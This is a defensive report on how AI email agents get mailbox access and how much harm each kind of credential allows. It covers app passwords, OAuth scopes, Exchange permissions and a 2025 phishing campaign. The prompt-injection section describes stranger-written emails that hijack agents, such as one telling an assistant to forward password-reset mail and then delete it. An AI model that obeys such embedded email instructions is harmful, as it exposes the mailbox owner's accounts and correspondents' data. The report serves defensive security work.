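# Security of AI agents that read and send email: app passwords, access tokens, approval, revocation and audit logs

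## How an AI agent gets into a mailbox

An email agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads a person's mail and chooses what to do about it. Software around the model carries out each choice, which developers call a tool call. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes how people already let such agents read everything that arrives, pick out what to ignore, draft some replies for approval, send others without asking, and accept or refuse meetings in a linked calendar.

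An AI agent needs a mailbox credential, which is any secret that lets a program act on a mailbox. It may be the account password, an app password (a separate long password that the mail provider makes for one program) or a token (a secret that the provider issues to a program, often with limits on its use). The credential determines how much harm can follow if the model makes a mistake, a stranger's message misleads the model, or someone steals the credential.

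The running example in this report is an invented accountant at a small firm, whose mailbox holds 40,000 messages. Suppliers write to her all week to ask whether the firm has paid an invoice or why a payment came up short. She gives an agent access to the mailbox and asks it to answer these questions. The agent probably needs only a few hundred of the messages for this job, but its access covers all 40,000 unless something limits it.

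### Two routes to the mail

The older route uses one protocol for reading mail and another for sending it. *Internet Message Access Protocol (IMAP)*, by Melnikov and Leiba, specifies the reading protocol, which has no command for sending mail. A program connects to the mail server and presents a credential, without which the server refuses most commands. After selecting a folder, the program can search the messages, fetch them whole or in part, and mark them as read or answered. It can also delete a message permanently by flagging it as deleted and later issuing an "expunge" command.

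An agent sends email through message submission, a variant of SMTP, the protocol mail servers use to pass messages to one another. *Message Submission for Mail* (Gellens and Klensin, 2011) separated submission from that server-to-server relay, at a time when infected computers were sending so much spam that many sites had blocked outbound traffic on the ordinary SMTP port. Relay servers often skip authentication, but a submission server, normally on port 587, must by default refuse a sender who has not logged in. The standard also allows the server's operator to check that the login has a right to the "from" address and that the user has permission to write to the recipient, but it requires neither check. An agent that uses this protocol therefore needs one connection to read mail and another to send it, and a valid login on the second may be all it needs to write to anyone.

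The newer route is a web interface, or API, run by the mail provider. *Introducing the new Gmail API* (DeFriez, 2014) cites early test results that suggested a large gain in speed over IMAP for web applications. It also lists a benefit that matters more for agents, which is that an app that only needs to send mail can ask for permission to do only that. Microsoft's counterpart is Microsoft Graph. According to Microsoft, an app can use it to draft, read, reply to, forward, send and delete messages for the signed-in user or, with a different type of permission, for any user in the organisation. That second type would give the invented accountant's agent access to everyone's mailbox at the firm instead of only hers.

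Both interfaces give access to the mailbox's settings as well as its messages. A Gmail filter can forward matching mail to another address, though someone must first register and verify that address, according to Google's *Gmail API overview*. Outlook's inbox rules can also forward mail, and an app can work with those rules through Graph. A forwarding rule keeps running on the provider's servers after the program that created it stops, so an agent with access to settings can have lasting effects that a read-only agent cannot.

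In Gmail, a program can replace the message in a draft any number of times. Sending the draft deletes it and creates a sent message that nobody can change. Microsoft lets a program either compose and send a message in one action or save a draft and send it later. Because saving and sending can be separate steps, an agent can be given draft-only access, where it writes the message and only a person can send it.

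### Authentication and authorisation

Each of these routes begins with a check on the credential. The check involves authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorisation, which determines what that party may do. Google's *Learn about authentication and authorization* gives the example of a hotel, where the desk clerk authenticates a guest by checking their ID, then authorises them to enter a room, the gym and the business centre by handing over a key. Microsoft defines the terms in much the same way and adds that multifactor authentication requires further proof, such as approval on a phone.

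The accountant authenticates herself when she types her password and confirms the login on her phone. She authorises the agent when she lets it read her mail. A full account password combines the two, because a program that logs in with it can generally do whatever the account's owner can. OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access without sharing the password, separates them by having the provider issue a token with named permissions, called scopes.

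Suppose the agent holds a valid credential with permission to send, and it emails the firm's payroll file to a supplier. The agent passes authentication because the credential is genuine, and authorisation because the credential covers sending. The accountant never wanted this message sent, but neither check tests for that. The provider can enforce the permission she gave, but has no record of why she gave it.

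### From instruction to sent message

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) divides an email agent into three parts: the language model, the agent software (which the paper calls the framework or middleware), and the mail service. The model interprets and produces text but, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "never runs anything on its own." The agent software assembles what the model reads, offers it a set of tools and executes the calls the model returns. The mail service stores the messages and performs the operations.

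With the accountant's agent, one request might go like this.

1. She types "answer the latest supplier question". The agent software sends the model her sentence, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools, say `search_email`, `create_draft` and `send_email`, each with a description and the arguments it takes.
2. The model returns a tool call: `search_email`, with "invoice" as the search term and the newest messages first. So far nothing has happened in the mailbox.
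3. The software attaches the credential and passes the search to the provider. The provider checks the credential, checks that it permits reading, and returns the matching messages.
4. The software adds those messages to the conversation and runs the model again. In the newest one, a paper supplier asks whether the firm has paid invoice 2214. The model returns a second search, for "2214".
5. The results include a bank confirmation dated 3 March. The model returns a `send_email` call containing the supplier's address and a two-sentence reply.
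6. The software attaches the credential again and submits the message, over port 587 or through the provider's API. The provider accepts it, and the reply leaves under the accountant's name.
7. The software passes the confirmation back to the model, which writes a closing line for the accountant: the supplier has its answer.

One short email took three calls to the mail provider and four runs of the model. The accountant saw only her own sentence and the closing line. Between steps 5 and 6 the message is only a proposal, so a developer can put an approval gate there, which is a check outside the model that holds an action until a person or a fixed rule allows it.

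In step 4, a stranger's words enter the model's input alongside the accountant's. Wu and colleagues write the context at step *t* as Cₜ = ⟨P, I, Mₜ, Ω⟩, where P is the system prompt, I the user's instruction, Mₜ the mail content retrieved so far and Ω the set of available tools. The developer supplies P and Ω, the user supplies I, and Mₜ comes from whoever has written to the mailbox. The model receives all four as parts of one context and uses them all to choose its next action.

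### Where the secret sits

The software handles the credential in steps 3 and 6, and the model doesn't need it. In OpenAI's sample code for developers, the model gives a `send_email` function a recipient and a body, but no password. Anthropic likewise says that Claude receives a tool's description and the result of running it, but never the code that runs in between.

Some products keep the secret out of the agent software entirely. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes giving the agent a placeholder, which is replaced with the real secret only as a request leaves for the outside service. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, uses a proxy on the host machine. The agent inside the sandbox has only a dummy value such as "proxy-managed", and the proxy puts the real one into the outgoing request if the request uses an encrypted connection.

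Most agents in use don't seem to work this way yet. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that in most production deployments the agent holds its own tokens, so an attacker who compromises the agent also gets the tokens. Developers can choose to keep tokens hidden from the agent, but it would be a mistake to assume that any particular agent is built that way.

Docker's proxy makes the credential hard to steal by hiding it from the agent, but even this careful design doesn't stop the agent from making bad choices. The proxy matches a request to a known service, selects the header and inserts the credential. If the agent tries to send the payroll file to a stranger, and the request fits the service's pattern, the proxy will supply the credential for that too.

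### Prompt injection, hijack and credential theft

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and its model treats as an instruction or a reason to act. It can be in an email's body, headers or attachments.

In a hijack, an attacker directs an agent's actions without obtaining its credential, so the attacker can do in the mailbox only what the agent can do.

In credential theft, an attacker obtains the agent's credential and uses the mailbox without the agent. Switching off the agent doesn't stop the attacker, who can log in for as long as the provider accepts the credential.

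Prompt injection is a method of attack that can lead to either of the other two, which are outcomes. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only the victim's email address and has no access to the device, credentials, mail server or agent software. The attacker sends an email and waits for the agent to read it. They hijacked all 63 of the applications they tested this way. The agent's permissions limit the damage, so a hijacker cannot delete mail through an agent that lacks permission to delete it.

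Some cases are harder to classify. If an attacker sends a message that gets the accountant's agent to copy its own token into a reply, the attack starts as a hijack and becomes credential theft once the attacker has the token. Stopping the agent no longer helps at that point, so the remedy has to change. If the agent instead confuses two suppliers and tells one what the firm pays the other, the harm may be just as bad, but it is a mistake because there is no attacker.

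*Agentic Email* reproduces a third case, an example from the programmer Simon Willison. A message addressed to "Simon's assistant" asks it to forward his password-reset emails to an outside address and then delete them from his inbox. If the agent complies, the attacker has hijacked the mailbox without obtaining its credential, and could use the forwarded emails to take over Simon's accounts elsewhere.

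### Why a mailbox is unlike most accounts

Willison's example works because so many other services treat control of an email address as proof of identity. They email a reset link to someone who forgets a password, and many services also email login codes. Wu and colleagues call email accounts and servers the "root of trust for digital identity". The accountant didn't give the agent her passwords for the firm's bank, payroll service or tax account. But if any of these accounts uses her address for recovery, an agent that can read her new mail can read the reset link. An attacker who steers the agent can request the link and have the agent forward it.

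Access to the archive also exposes people other than the mailbox's owner, since they wrote most of the messages and had no say in whether a program would later read them. The invented accountant's 40,000 messages include clients' tax returns, a colleague's letter about sick leave, and a dispute with a former partner. A search for "invoice" could return any of these, because people mention invoices in all sorts of messages.

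A mailbox also accepts text from anyone who has its address, so a stranger can put text in front of an email agent. A payroll system or a shared folder normally accepts entries only from authorized users. *Agentic Email* applies Willison's phrase "the lethal trifecta" to the combination of untrusted content, sensitive information and a way to communicate with the outside. Direct access to an email account gives an agent all three, even before it connects to anything else.

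An agent that works through the accountant's own login sends mail under her name. Organisations can show that one party is writing for another. When a human assistant with delegate rights sends a message for a mailbox owner in Outlook, for example, the software puts the assistant's account in the "sender" field and the owner in the "from" field. In most cases, though, Outlook puts the signed-in user in both fields, and it does the same when the agent uses the accountant's login. The paper supplier receives a message from her real address, sent through her firm's real mail service, and unless the text mentions an agent, the supplier will take it as her word that the firm paid on 3 March.

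## App passwords: what they grant and what they cannot limit

An app password is a long random string that a mail provider generates for one program, and it works without the second login factor. Google's *Sign in with app passwords* describes app passwords as a option for a "less secure app or device" that can't take the user through Google's login page. On the same page, Google advises against using them and calls them unnecessary in most cases.

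People easily confuse an app password with other secrets. The accountant chose her account password, and she also needs her phone to log in with it. An API key is a string that a service issues to a developer. It often identifies only the developer's program, so it may not give access to anyone's mailbox. An OAuth token gives access to a mailbox within its scopes, but the provider issues it to the app after the user agrees on the provider's own page, so the user never has to copy it.

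Apple's term for its version, "app-specific password", is misleading. According to an answer in *App-specific password*, a thread on Apple's support forum, the user never specifies an app, and Apple accepts the password from any app. Google does ask for an app name, but Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak (2025) point out in *Same Sea, New Phish*, a report from the research group Citizen Lab, that the name is only a label and can be any text. An app password is therefore a bearer credential, a secret that works for whoever holds it. If the accountant names hers "supplier agent", a thief who gets it can still use it in an ordinary mail program.

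### From the settings page to the mail server

Suppose the accountant's mailbox is on Gmail. She turns on 2-Step Verification, Google's name for a second login factor, because Google won't create an app password without it. On the app passwords page, she types a name for the password, and Google displays the 16-character password once. She copies it into the agent's configuration file, next to her email address and the names of the IMAP and SMTP servers.

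From then on, the software sends her address and the app password each time it logs in to either server. Microsoft calls this basic authentication. Its *Modern Authentication Methods now needed to continue syncing Outlook Email* (2024) warns that the method makes credentials easier for attackers to capture, and that programs often save them on the user's device.

The server accepts the app password without requiring a code or a tap on the phone. An agent that checks for supplier mail at three in the morning couldn't answer such a request, and the accountant would be asleep. Fastmail, a paid email service, similarly explains that mail programs have to save the password because they connect constantly, and that they don't support two-step verification. The accountant has to turn on two-step verification to get an app password, even though the app password then lets a program in without the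 second step.

Copying an app password from wherever someone has saved it is far easier than guessing it. Fastmail's app passwords are 16 characters long, with 32 possible characters in each position, which gives 32¹⁶ = 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, combinations. An attacker trying a million a second would need about 38 billion years to try them all, and Fastmail also limits the rate of attempts.

An agent's app password may be stored on the machine the agent runs on. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) installed OpenClaw, an agent that can use a computer's files and programs, on a rented server with a live Gmail test account. It could also browse the web, read local files and receive messages from three chat apps. If the accountant stores her app password as plain text on such a machine, the agent that reads strangers' mail may also be able to read the password.

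### What the five providers offer

Most large providers let the user choose little more than the app password's name. For Yahoo accounts, Microsoft tells Outlook users to turn on two-step verification, pick "Outlook Desktop" from a list and click a button. Apple's *Access your iCloud Mail, Calendar and Contacts in third-party apps* describes app-specific passwords as a fallback for apps that don't support Apple's authorisation. Microsoft's *Create app passwords for your work or school account* says the organisation's administrator decides whether people can use them. For personal accounts, Microsoft's *How to get and use app passwords* describes them as a way to sign in on older devices, such as the Xbox 360.

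| Provider | Who may create one | What it reaches | Reading only or sending only? | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Users with 2-Step Verification, unless they have joined Advanced Protection, a programme for people at high risk | The Google Account, including all mail | No such option | No date given; a change of account password revokes it |
| Microsoft, personal | Users with two-step verification | Older apps and devices, but apparently no longer Outlook.com mail | No such option | No date given |
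| Microsoft, work or school | Users whose administrator allows it, up to 40 each | Apps that don't support two-step verification; for Exchange Online mail, sending at most | No such option, though the mail protocols for reading already refuse it | No date given |
| Apple | Apple Account holders, up to 25 active at once | iCloud Mail, Calendar and Contacts | No such option | No date given; a change of the main password revokes all of them |
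| Yahoo | Users with two-step verification | Yahoo Mail | No such option in the setup guides | No date given |
| Fastmail | Users on any plan above Basic | The user's choice of mail, contacts, calendars or files | Sending only, yes; no option for reading only | No date given |

An app password has no end date, so it probably lasts until someone deletes it or some other event cancels it. Apple limits users to 25 app passwords and cancels them all when the main password changes, according to Apple guidance that a user posted in the forum thread *How do I remove app specific passwords?*. Leave Me Alone's *How to connect a Yahoo Mail account* warns that Yahoo has disabled app passwords for some users.

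It is less clear whether an employee on Google Workspace, Google's paid service for organisations, can create an app password. Scott-Railton and colleagues report that Google is phasing these passwords out of Workspace under a plan it first announced in 2019. But the hosting company Rebel's guide, *How to Create an App Password in Google Workspace*, gives steps for users with an address at their own domain. Both could be right if Google has ended login with the ordinary account password but kept app passwords. An administrator can settle the matter for one organisation with a setting, described in Google's *Recommendations for setting up IMAP*, that admits only named mail programs that use OAuth.

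Microsoft's pages conflict on whether app passwords still work for personal accounts. Its instructions for app passwords still cover Outlook 2010 and the default mail app on Android phones. But Microsoft announced in 2024 that basic authentication would stop working for every Outlook account on 16 September that year, and Slipstick, an Outlook help site, explains that any program using an app password is using basic authentication. *Request to Enable SMTP Authentication for ClientCare Email Sending* (2026) describes an attempt in May 2026 to send mail from an outlook.com address with an app password. The server refused the login with the message "basic authentication is disabled". An app password for a personal Microsoft account may still sign in an old console, but an agent can't rely on it for mail.

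### Fastmail's narrower passwords

Fastmail lets users limit an app password to mail, contacts or calendars, and narrow it further within mail. Realmac Software's *Using Fastmail*, a guide to sending website forms by email, and Warsaw Dynamics' *SMTP server* both tell readers to limit the password to SMTP. A program with an SMTP-only password can send mail but can't open the mailbox.

A thief who stole an SMTP-only password could write to suppliers in the accountant's name, and might well persuade a client to pay into the wrong account, but couldn't read the tax returns in her archive or collect a password-reset link. Such a password wouldn't be enough for her agent, though, because the agent has to read a supplier's question before it can answer.

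Fastmail doesn't list a read-only app password. Limiting an app password to IMAP wouldn't make it read-only, since IMAP also has commands that delete messages. A program can open a folder in read-only mode, but that mode is optional, and the program can open the same folder with write access next time.

Fastmail has a separate kind of secret for access that the provider itself restricts. Fastmail's *API tokens* describes tokens that the user creates and copies by hand, much like app passwords. Tokens for JMAP, a newer mail protocol, can be read-only. Tokens for MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to outside services, have separate permissions for reading, making changes and sending. If the accountant grants reading and changes but not sending, her agent can draft emails but cannot send them. It can also delete her mail, because drafting and deleting fall under the same permission.

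Fastmail's SMTP-only option shows that a provider can limit what an app password grants. *Apple ID's two-factor and app-specific passwords leave a lot to be desired*, a personal blog post from 2019, complained that Apple offered no such limits, although OAuth logins elsewhere did. The larger providers seem to have chosen not to add these limits to a feature they would rather people stopped using.

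### Why agent software asks for them

To use OAuth, a developer normally has to register the app with each provider, which may review it before giving it access to users' mail. Canopy, a software maker, tells its customers that Yahoo reviews apps internally before they can use OAuth, so Canopy asks Yahoo users to generate an app password instead.

Apple's approval process is harder to find. *Apple Account authorization instead of app-specific-password*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes an app that watches a mailbox for scams. The app had already passed a security assessment and been approved for Gmail. For iCloud, its developer couldn't find out what makes an app "supported", how to apply, or how the technical side works. The remaining option was an app-specific password, which doesn't require Apple's approval.

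Someone who sets up an agent at home has even less reason to go through registration and review, because an app password requires neither and works with any software library that can handle IMAP and SMTP. In Realmac Software's instructions for Fastmail, for example, the user enters only a server name, port, encryption setting, email address and password. The same program can work with another provider if the user changes those values and the provider still accepts passwords.

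App passwords save the developer from building separate permissions for reading, drafting and sending, but the user ends up granting all three. The setup instructions rarely make this clear. With OAuth, the accountant would see a list of the permissions the agent requests before agreeing. Instead, she pastes in a 16-character app password and has to work out for herself that it covers the whole mailbox.

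Nylas, which sells email software to developers, offers mailboxes that belong to agents. The agent can work through the Nylas API while a person uses an app password to log in to the same mailbox from an ordinary mail program, such as Thunderbird. If that password leaks, the thief gets the agent's correspondence but not the accountant's 40,000 messages, which are in a different mailbox.

### Is it enough that the user can delete one separately?

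People often defend app passwords as safe enough because a user can delete one without affecting anything else, and much of this is true. If the accountant gave her agent the account password and then stopped trusting the agent, she would have to change that password everywhere she uses it. If she gave it an app password instead, she could delete that password, and her phone and laptop would keep working. Fastmail also lets her disable an app password temporarily. A thief can't use a Fastmail app password to change her settings or her account password, so she should still be able to log in and delete it. Because the provider generates the app password at random, it won't match a password she uses on another site.

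Deleting a stolen app password helps only once the account owner knows she needs to do it. Fastmail shows the time, IP address and approximate location of an app password's most recent use. That is useful for a program that logs in once a week, but an agent might log in every five minutes, and its next login would probably replace the thief's on that screen. According to the 2019 blog post about Apple, the company didn't show whether an app-specific password was in use at all.

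By the time she notices, the thief may have copied the archive, including her tax returns, or reset her bank password, and deleting the app password won't undo either. In a hijack, the attacker works through the agent and doesn't need a stolen copy of the password. Deleting the agent's own password would block the attacker, but it would also stop the agent from answering suppliers.

The argument is a good reason to use an app password instead of the account password, but not a good reason to give an agent access to the whole mailbox. It is strongest for cases like the website form, where a thief who steals the SMTP-only password can't read any mail before the owner finds out.

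### The 2025 campaign

From at least April to early June 2025, attackers targeting prominent academics and critics of Russia persuaded victims to create app passwords and hand them over. Google's threat intelligence group, which described the campaign in *What's in an ASP?* (Roncone and Shields, 2025), calls the attackers UNC6293 and considers them likely to be working for the Russian state. It links them, with low confidence, to APT29, a hacking group that Scott-Railton and colleagues connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Neither report mentions an AI agent in the victims' mailboxes, but the attack depended on the same kind of credential that many agents can use.

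One target was Keir Giles, a British expert on the Russian military. Scott-Railton and colleagues helped him investigate the attack. On 22 May he received an invitation to a consultation from a "Claudie S. Weber", who claimed to work at the US State Department. The email came from a Gmail account, with four addresses at the department's real domain copied in. The researchers found no evidence that Weber exists. They think the attacker invented the four addresses, knowing that the department's mail server doesn't return an error when an address is fake.

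Giles replied that the date might not suit him. The attacker didn't press him, and suggested that he join the department's "MS DoS Guest Tenant" platform for future meetings. The attacker sent a polished, malware-free PDF with instructions to create an app password, enter "ms.state.gov" as the app name and send the password to his contact. When Giles had difficulty with some of his accounts, the attacker asked for screenshots and helped him through the steps. The exchange lasted several weeks and more than ten rounds, and Giles sent app passwords for more than one account.

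The attackers then set up a mail program with the app passwords they had collected, probably to read the victims' correspondence. They no longer needed the victims' phones or account passwords. Google eventually spotted the activity and locked the accounts. When Giles regained access to his account, he found a notice in his activity log about a suspicious login attempt on 4 June.

When someone creates an app password, Google notifies the Gmail account, the recovery address and every device signed in to the account, so that the user can check that they intended it. This notice couldn't alert Giles to the deception, because he had meant to create the password and the attackers had misled him only about what it was for.

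Scott-Railton and colleagues suggest a warning on the page where users create app passwords, regular reminders that the passwords exist, and an approval step when a program first connects with a new one. The approval step seems the most promising, because it would come when the attacker's program tried to log in. Google's Advanced Protection Program doesn't let users create app passwords at all.

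The attackers continued after both reports came out in June. In an update dated 10 July, Roncone and Shields describe new accounts, new names for the app passwords, and renewed contact with people who had answered the first time. The group also tried to get targets to link an attacker's device to their Microsoft 365 accounts through Microsoft's own login process, so getting rid of app passwords would have stopped only one version of the attack.

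An agent's setup guide can look a lot like that PDF, with steps for opening the security settings, creating an app password, naming it and copying it somewhere else. A fake guide for an email agent could include the same steps, and a user who had already followed a real guide might not find them strange.

### Exchange Online's timetable

Microsoft is gradually removing password login from Exchange Online, its mail service for organisations. Microsoft's *Deprecation of Basic authentication in Exchange Online* says that the change also blocks app passwords, and that IMAP no longer accepts basic authentication. The remaining exception is SMTP AUTH, the login step for programs that send mail, so an agent with an app password may still be able to send through Exchange Online, but it can't use that password to read mail over IMAP.

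The date for SMTP has moved several times. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Delays Retirement of Basic Authentication for SMTP AUTH* recounts that Microsoft began removing password login from the other protocols in October 2022 and planned to finish with SMTP in September 2025. After customers objected, it decided to reject a small share of messages from 1 March 2026 and all of them by 30 April. On 27 January 2026 it postponed that too. Microsoft's *Updated Exchange Online SMTP AUTH Basic Authentication Deprecation Timeline* (2026) gives these dates:

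- **Until December 2026:** password login to SMTP works as before.
- **End of December 2026:** Microsoft turns it off by default for existing customers, but their administrators can turn it back on.
- **After December 2026:** new customers don't get it by default, and OAuth is the supported method.
- **Second half of 2027:** Microsoft announces the date on which it will remove password login for good.

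The 2027 entry is only for an announcement, so the removal itself could come later. Microsoft doesn't say whether administrators at new customers will be able to turn password login on. Office 365 for IT Pros assumes they won't, but a reader who asked under Microsoft's post had received no reply. Microsoft doesn't seem to have changed these dates since, and itelio's *(Updated) Exchange Online to retire Basic Auth for Client Submission (SMTP AUTH)*, a repost of Microsoft's notice to administrators, gives the same ones.

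Microsoft attributes the delay to the trouble its customers have with old email systems. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that an organisation can rewrite its own scripts, but only the manufacturer can update an office printer or scanner that emails documents. This reason for delay doesn't apply to agents, because their developers can update them to use OAuth logins, which SMTP will continue to accept.

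If the accountant's firm uses Exchange Online and her agent uses a password to send email, the agent's replies to suppliers will stop around the new year unless the administrator intervenes. The quickest fix will be to turn password login back on, which the firm could then keep using until a date Microsoft has not yet announced.

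## OAuth tokens and scopes: which limits hold

How much an OAuth token limits an agent's access depends on which scopes the provider offers and which the developer requests. For example, Microsoft offers a scope that lets an agent write drafts but not send them, while every Gmail scope that allows writing drafts also allows sending.

### From the consent screen to the first request

An agent usually gets its tokens through OAuth's authorisation-code flow. If the accountant's mailbox is on Gmail, the flow has six steps, which use the fields in Google's reference for its login endpoints.

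1. She clicks "connect Gmail" in the agent's settings, and the agent software sends her browser to Google's authorisation page. The request contains the software's client ID (an identifier its developer got from Google), the scopes it wants, a return address and a random `state` value. It also contains `access_type=offline`, without which Google won't issue a refresh token.
2. She logs in to Google with her password and her phone. Google shows her a consent screen that lists the permissions the app wants.
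3. She agrees, and Google sends her browser back to the return address with a short-lived code. The address must exactly match one the developer registered. The software checks that the `state` value matches, which tells it that the response belongs to a request it made.
4. The agent's server sends the code straight to Google, along with the client ID and a client secret. Google returns an access token, its lifetime in seconds, the scopes it covers and a refresh token.
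5. The software attaches the access token to each Gmail request. Gmail checks that the token is valid and that its scopes authorise the operation.
6. When the access token expires, typically after about an hour, the software uses the refresh token to get a new one. The accountant doesn't have to do anything, so the agent can keep working overnight.

The code in step 3 keeps the access token out of the browser's address bar. Google supports another flow that puts the token there, but strongly discourages it. Like an app password, the token is a bearer credential, so anyone who has it can use it. Some other systems bind a token to the program that obtained it.

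If the developer sets `include_granted_scopes`, a new authorisation also includes every scope the user has already given that app. For example, if the accountant let the app send newsletters for her last year and connects its reading feature today, the new token could both read and send email.

When software refreshes an access token, it can ask for fewer scopes than the user granted. A developer could use a read-only token while the model goes through supplier mail, and wait until a person approves the reply before requesting a token that can send. The refresh token still carries the full grant, so it would have to be stored where the agent can't reach it.

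For Microsoft accounts, an app requests a refresh token with the `offline_access` scope, which Microsoft's login library requests by default. Microsoft notes that this scope gives the app no additional permissions, but it does let the agent use its existing permissions when the accountant isn't there.

### One mailbox or everyone's

Microsoft calls its scopes permissions, and many come in two types with the same name. The delegated type of `Mail.Read` lets an app read the signed-in user's mailbox. The application type lets it read every mailbox in the organisation "without a signed-in user". With the application type of `Mail.Send`, an agent could email suppliers as the accountant or email staff as the managing director. An administrator must consent to application permissions.

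Delegated access can also extend beyond one mailbox. `Mail.Read.Shared` covers any mail the user can open, including mail other people have shared with the user. If an accountant can read the director's mailbox, an agent to which she grants this permission can read it too.

Microsoft's *Announcing Public Preview of Role Based Access Control for Applications* (2022) acknowledged that granting application permissions across a whole organisation leads to "over-privileged applications". The feature it announced lets an Exchange administrator limit an app to chosen mailboxes. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission* recommends the feature for `Mail.ReadWrite` as well as `Mail.Send`.

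If the accountant's firm uses Exchange Online and moves its supplier correspondence into a shared mailbox, an administrator could confine the agent to that mailbox, as Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* describes.

1. Define a management scope, which is a filter that selects mailboxes by their properties, such as membership of a group. Exchange counts only direct members of the group.
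2. Create a pointer in Exchange to the agent's service principal, which is the app's identity in Entra ID, Microsoft's directory of users and apps.
3. Assign the agent a role over that management scope, such as "Application Mail.Read".
4. Remove any organisation-wide `Mail.Read` permission the agent has in Entra ID.
5. Run Microsoft's test command against the shared mailbox and against one that should be off limits.

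Without step 4, the other steps wouldn't limit the agent's access. Exchange combines the permissions granted in Exchange with those granted in Entra ID, so an agent with `Mail.Read` for one mailbox in Exchange and for all mailboxes in Entra ID can read them all. The test in step 5 wouldn't catch this, because it ignores permissions from Entra ID. It also bypasses the cache that Exchange uses for real requests, so it may show the new limit while an active app keeps its old access for up to two hours.

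This method replaces an older one, Application Access Policies, which the Graph permissions reference still mentions. Neither method can limit an agent to certain messages in a mailbox.

### What each scope allows

The first table gives Google's own descriptions of the Gmail scopes, some shortened. The last column gives Google's classification of each scope, which determines how closely Google reviews an app that requests it.

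| Gmail scope | Official description | Reads message text? | Sends? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.labels` | "See and edit your email labels" | No | No | Non-sensitive |
| `gmail.send` | "Send email on your behalf" | No | Yes | Sensitive |
| `gmail.metadata` | "View your email message metadata" | No, only labels and headers | No | Restricted |
| `gmail.readonly` | "View your email messages and settings" | Yes | No | Restricted |
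| `gmail.insert` | "Add emails into your Gmail mailbox" | No | No | Restricted |
| `gmail.compose` | "Manage drafts and send emails" | Drafts only | Yes | Restricted |
| `gmail.modify` | "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account" | Yes | Yes | Restricted |
| `gmail.settings.basic` | "See, edit, create, or change your email settings and filters" | No | No | Restricted |
| `gmail.settings.sharing` | "Manage your sensitive mail settings" | No | No | Restricted, for administrative use only |
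| `mail.google.com` | "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email" | Yes | Yes | Restricted |

For Graph, the table shows the delegated type of each permission. The last column follows Microsoft's permissions reference, but an organisation can set a stricter rule.

| Graph permission | Official description | Reads message text? | Sends? | Needs an administrator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
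| `Mail.ReadBasic` | "Read user basic mail" | No | No | No |
| `Mail.Read` | "Read user mail" | Yes | No | No |
| `Mail.ReadWrite` | "Read and write access to user mail" | Yes | No | No |
| `Mail.Send` | "Send mail as a user" | No | Yes | No |
| `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` | "Read and write user mailbox settings" | No | No, but rules can forward mail | No |
| `Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite` | "Read and write the user's mail, including modifying existing non-draft mails" | Yes | No | Yes |

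Some scopes grant more access than their names suggest. `gmail.modify` allows sending as well as changes to labels and folders. `gmail.metadata` gives access to headers, which include subject lines, and a subject line such as "Your sick leave from Monday" reveals most of what the message says.

On Microsoft Graph, `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` lets an app create forwarding rules, even though it doesn't include sending mail. Gmail is stricter, because adding a forwarding address requires `gmail.settings.sharing`, which only Workspace customers can use, and only through a program that an administrator has authorised to act for users across the organisation.

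Google also has four scopes for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail. These scopes allow reading or replying only while the add-on is running or the user is interacting with it. The accountant could open a supplier's message, click the add-on and get a suggested reply. The scopes give much less access than `gmail.readonly`, but they wouldn't suit an agent that answers suppliers at night or searches the archive for a bank confirmation.

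Often more than one scope authorises the same operation. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's scope tables for 517 APIs and Microsoft's table for Graph, and quotes Google's statement that the choice of scope "is left to the developer". There isn't always a single narrowest scope. An agent that only needs to read the accountant's mail filters could use `gmail.readonly`, which also lets it read all her mail, or `gmail.settings.basic`, which also lets it change the filters. Neither scope contains the other, so the developer has to decide which risk is worse.

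### Google's reviews and Microsoft's consent rules

Google requires only basic verification for non-sensitive scopes and further verification for sensitive ones. Restricted scopes, which give wide access to user data, have their own verification process. An app that stores restricted data on servers or transmits it must also go through a security assessment. An email agent that passes messages to a model on a company's servers would probably need one.

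During verification, the developer has to explain why the app needs each scope. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* says reviewers may recommend a narrower scope, and that Google rejects scope requests for features the developer hasn't built yet. An unverified app shows users a warning and is limited to 100 new users. Someone who builds an agent for their own mailbox may therefore never go through verification.

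Google's scope classes can be a poor guide to the harm an agent might do, though they make sense as a measure of how much user data an app can see. Google puts `gmail.metadata` in the restricted class and `gmail.send` in the less strict sensitive class, and it requires no outside assessment of an app that uses only sensitive scopes. Yet an agent that can only send email could still give a client the wrong bank details, and the client might pay into that account.

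Microsoft relies more on the customer's administrator. It announced in *Upcoming secure-by-default changes for Exchange APIs* (2026) that, from June 2026, third-party apps in organisations on its default consent policy would need an administrator's approval for additional permissions to access Exchange data, covering contacts, people and tasks. Since the notice calls these permissions additional, mail permissions probably needed approval already. Users can still approve certain popular mail apps themselves, and existing consents continue to work. If the accountant connected a little-known agent before the rules changed, it may still have access that she could no longer grant on her own.

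### Editing mail that has already arrived

An app with `Mail.ReadWrite` can currently change the subject, body or recipients of a message the user has received. The accountant's agent could replace the bank details in a supplier's email from March, and the message would still appear to come from the supplier.

Microsoft plans to start blocking these changes on 31 December 2026, according to its *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026). From then on, an app will need `Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite`, or the version of it for shared mailboxes or for all mailboxes, to make them. All three permissions require an administrator's consent. Apps with `Mail.ReadWrite` will still be able to edit drafts and mark messages as read. The new permission doesn't include sending, according to *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite*, an entry in an online reference to Graph permissions.

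An agent that sorts mail or answers suppliers has no reason to rewrite the messages it receives. A developer might still request the new permission to prevent errors after the deadline, and the agent would then keep the ability to rewrite them, which Microsoft is trying to remove. In a comment under the announcement, a Microsoft manager advises using the permission only in code that modifies sensitive properties of non-draft messages.

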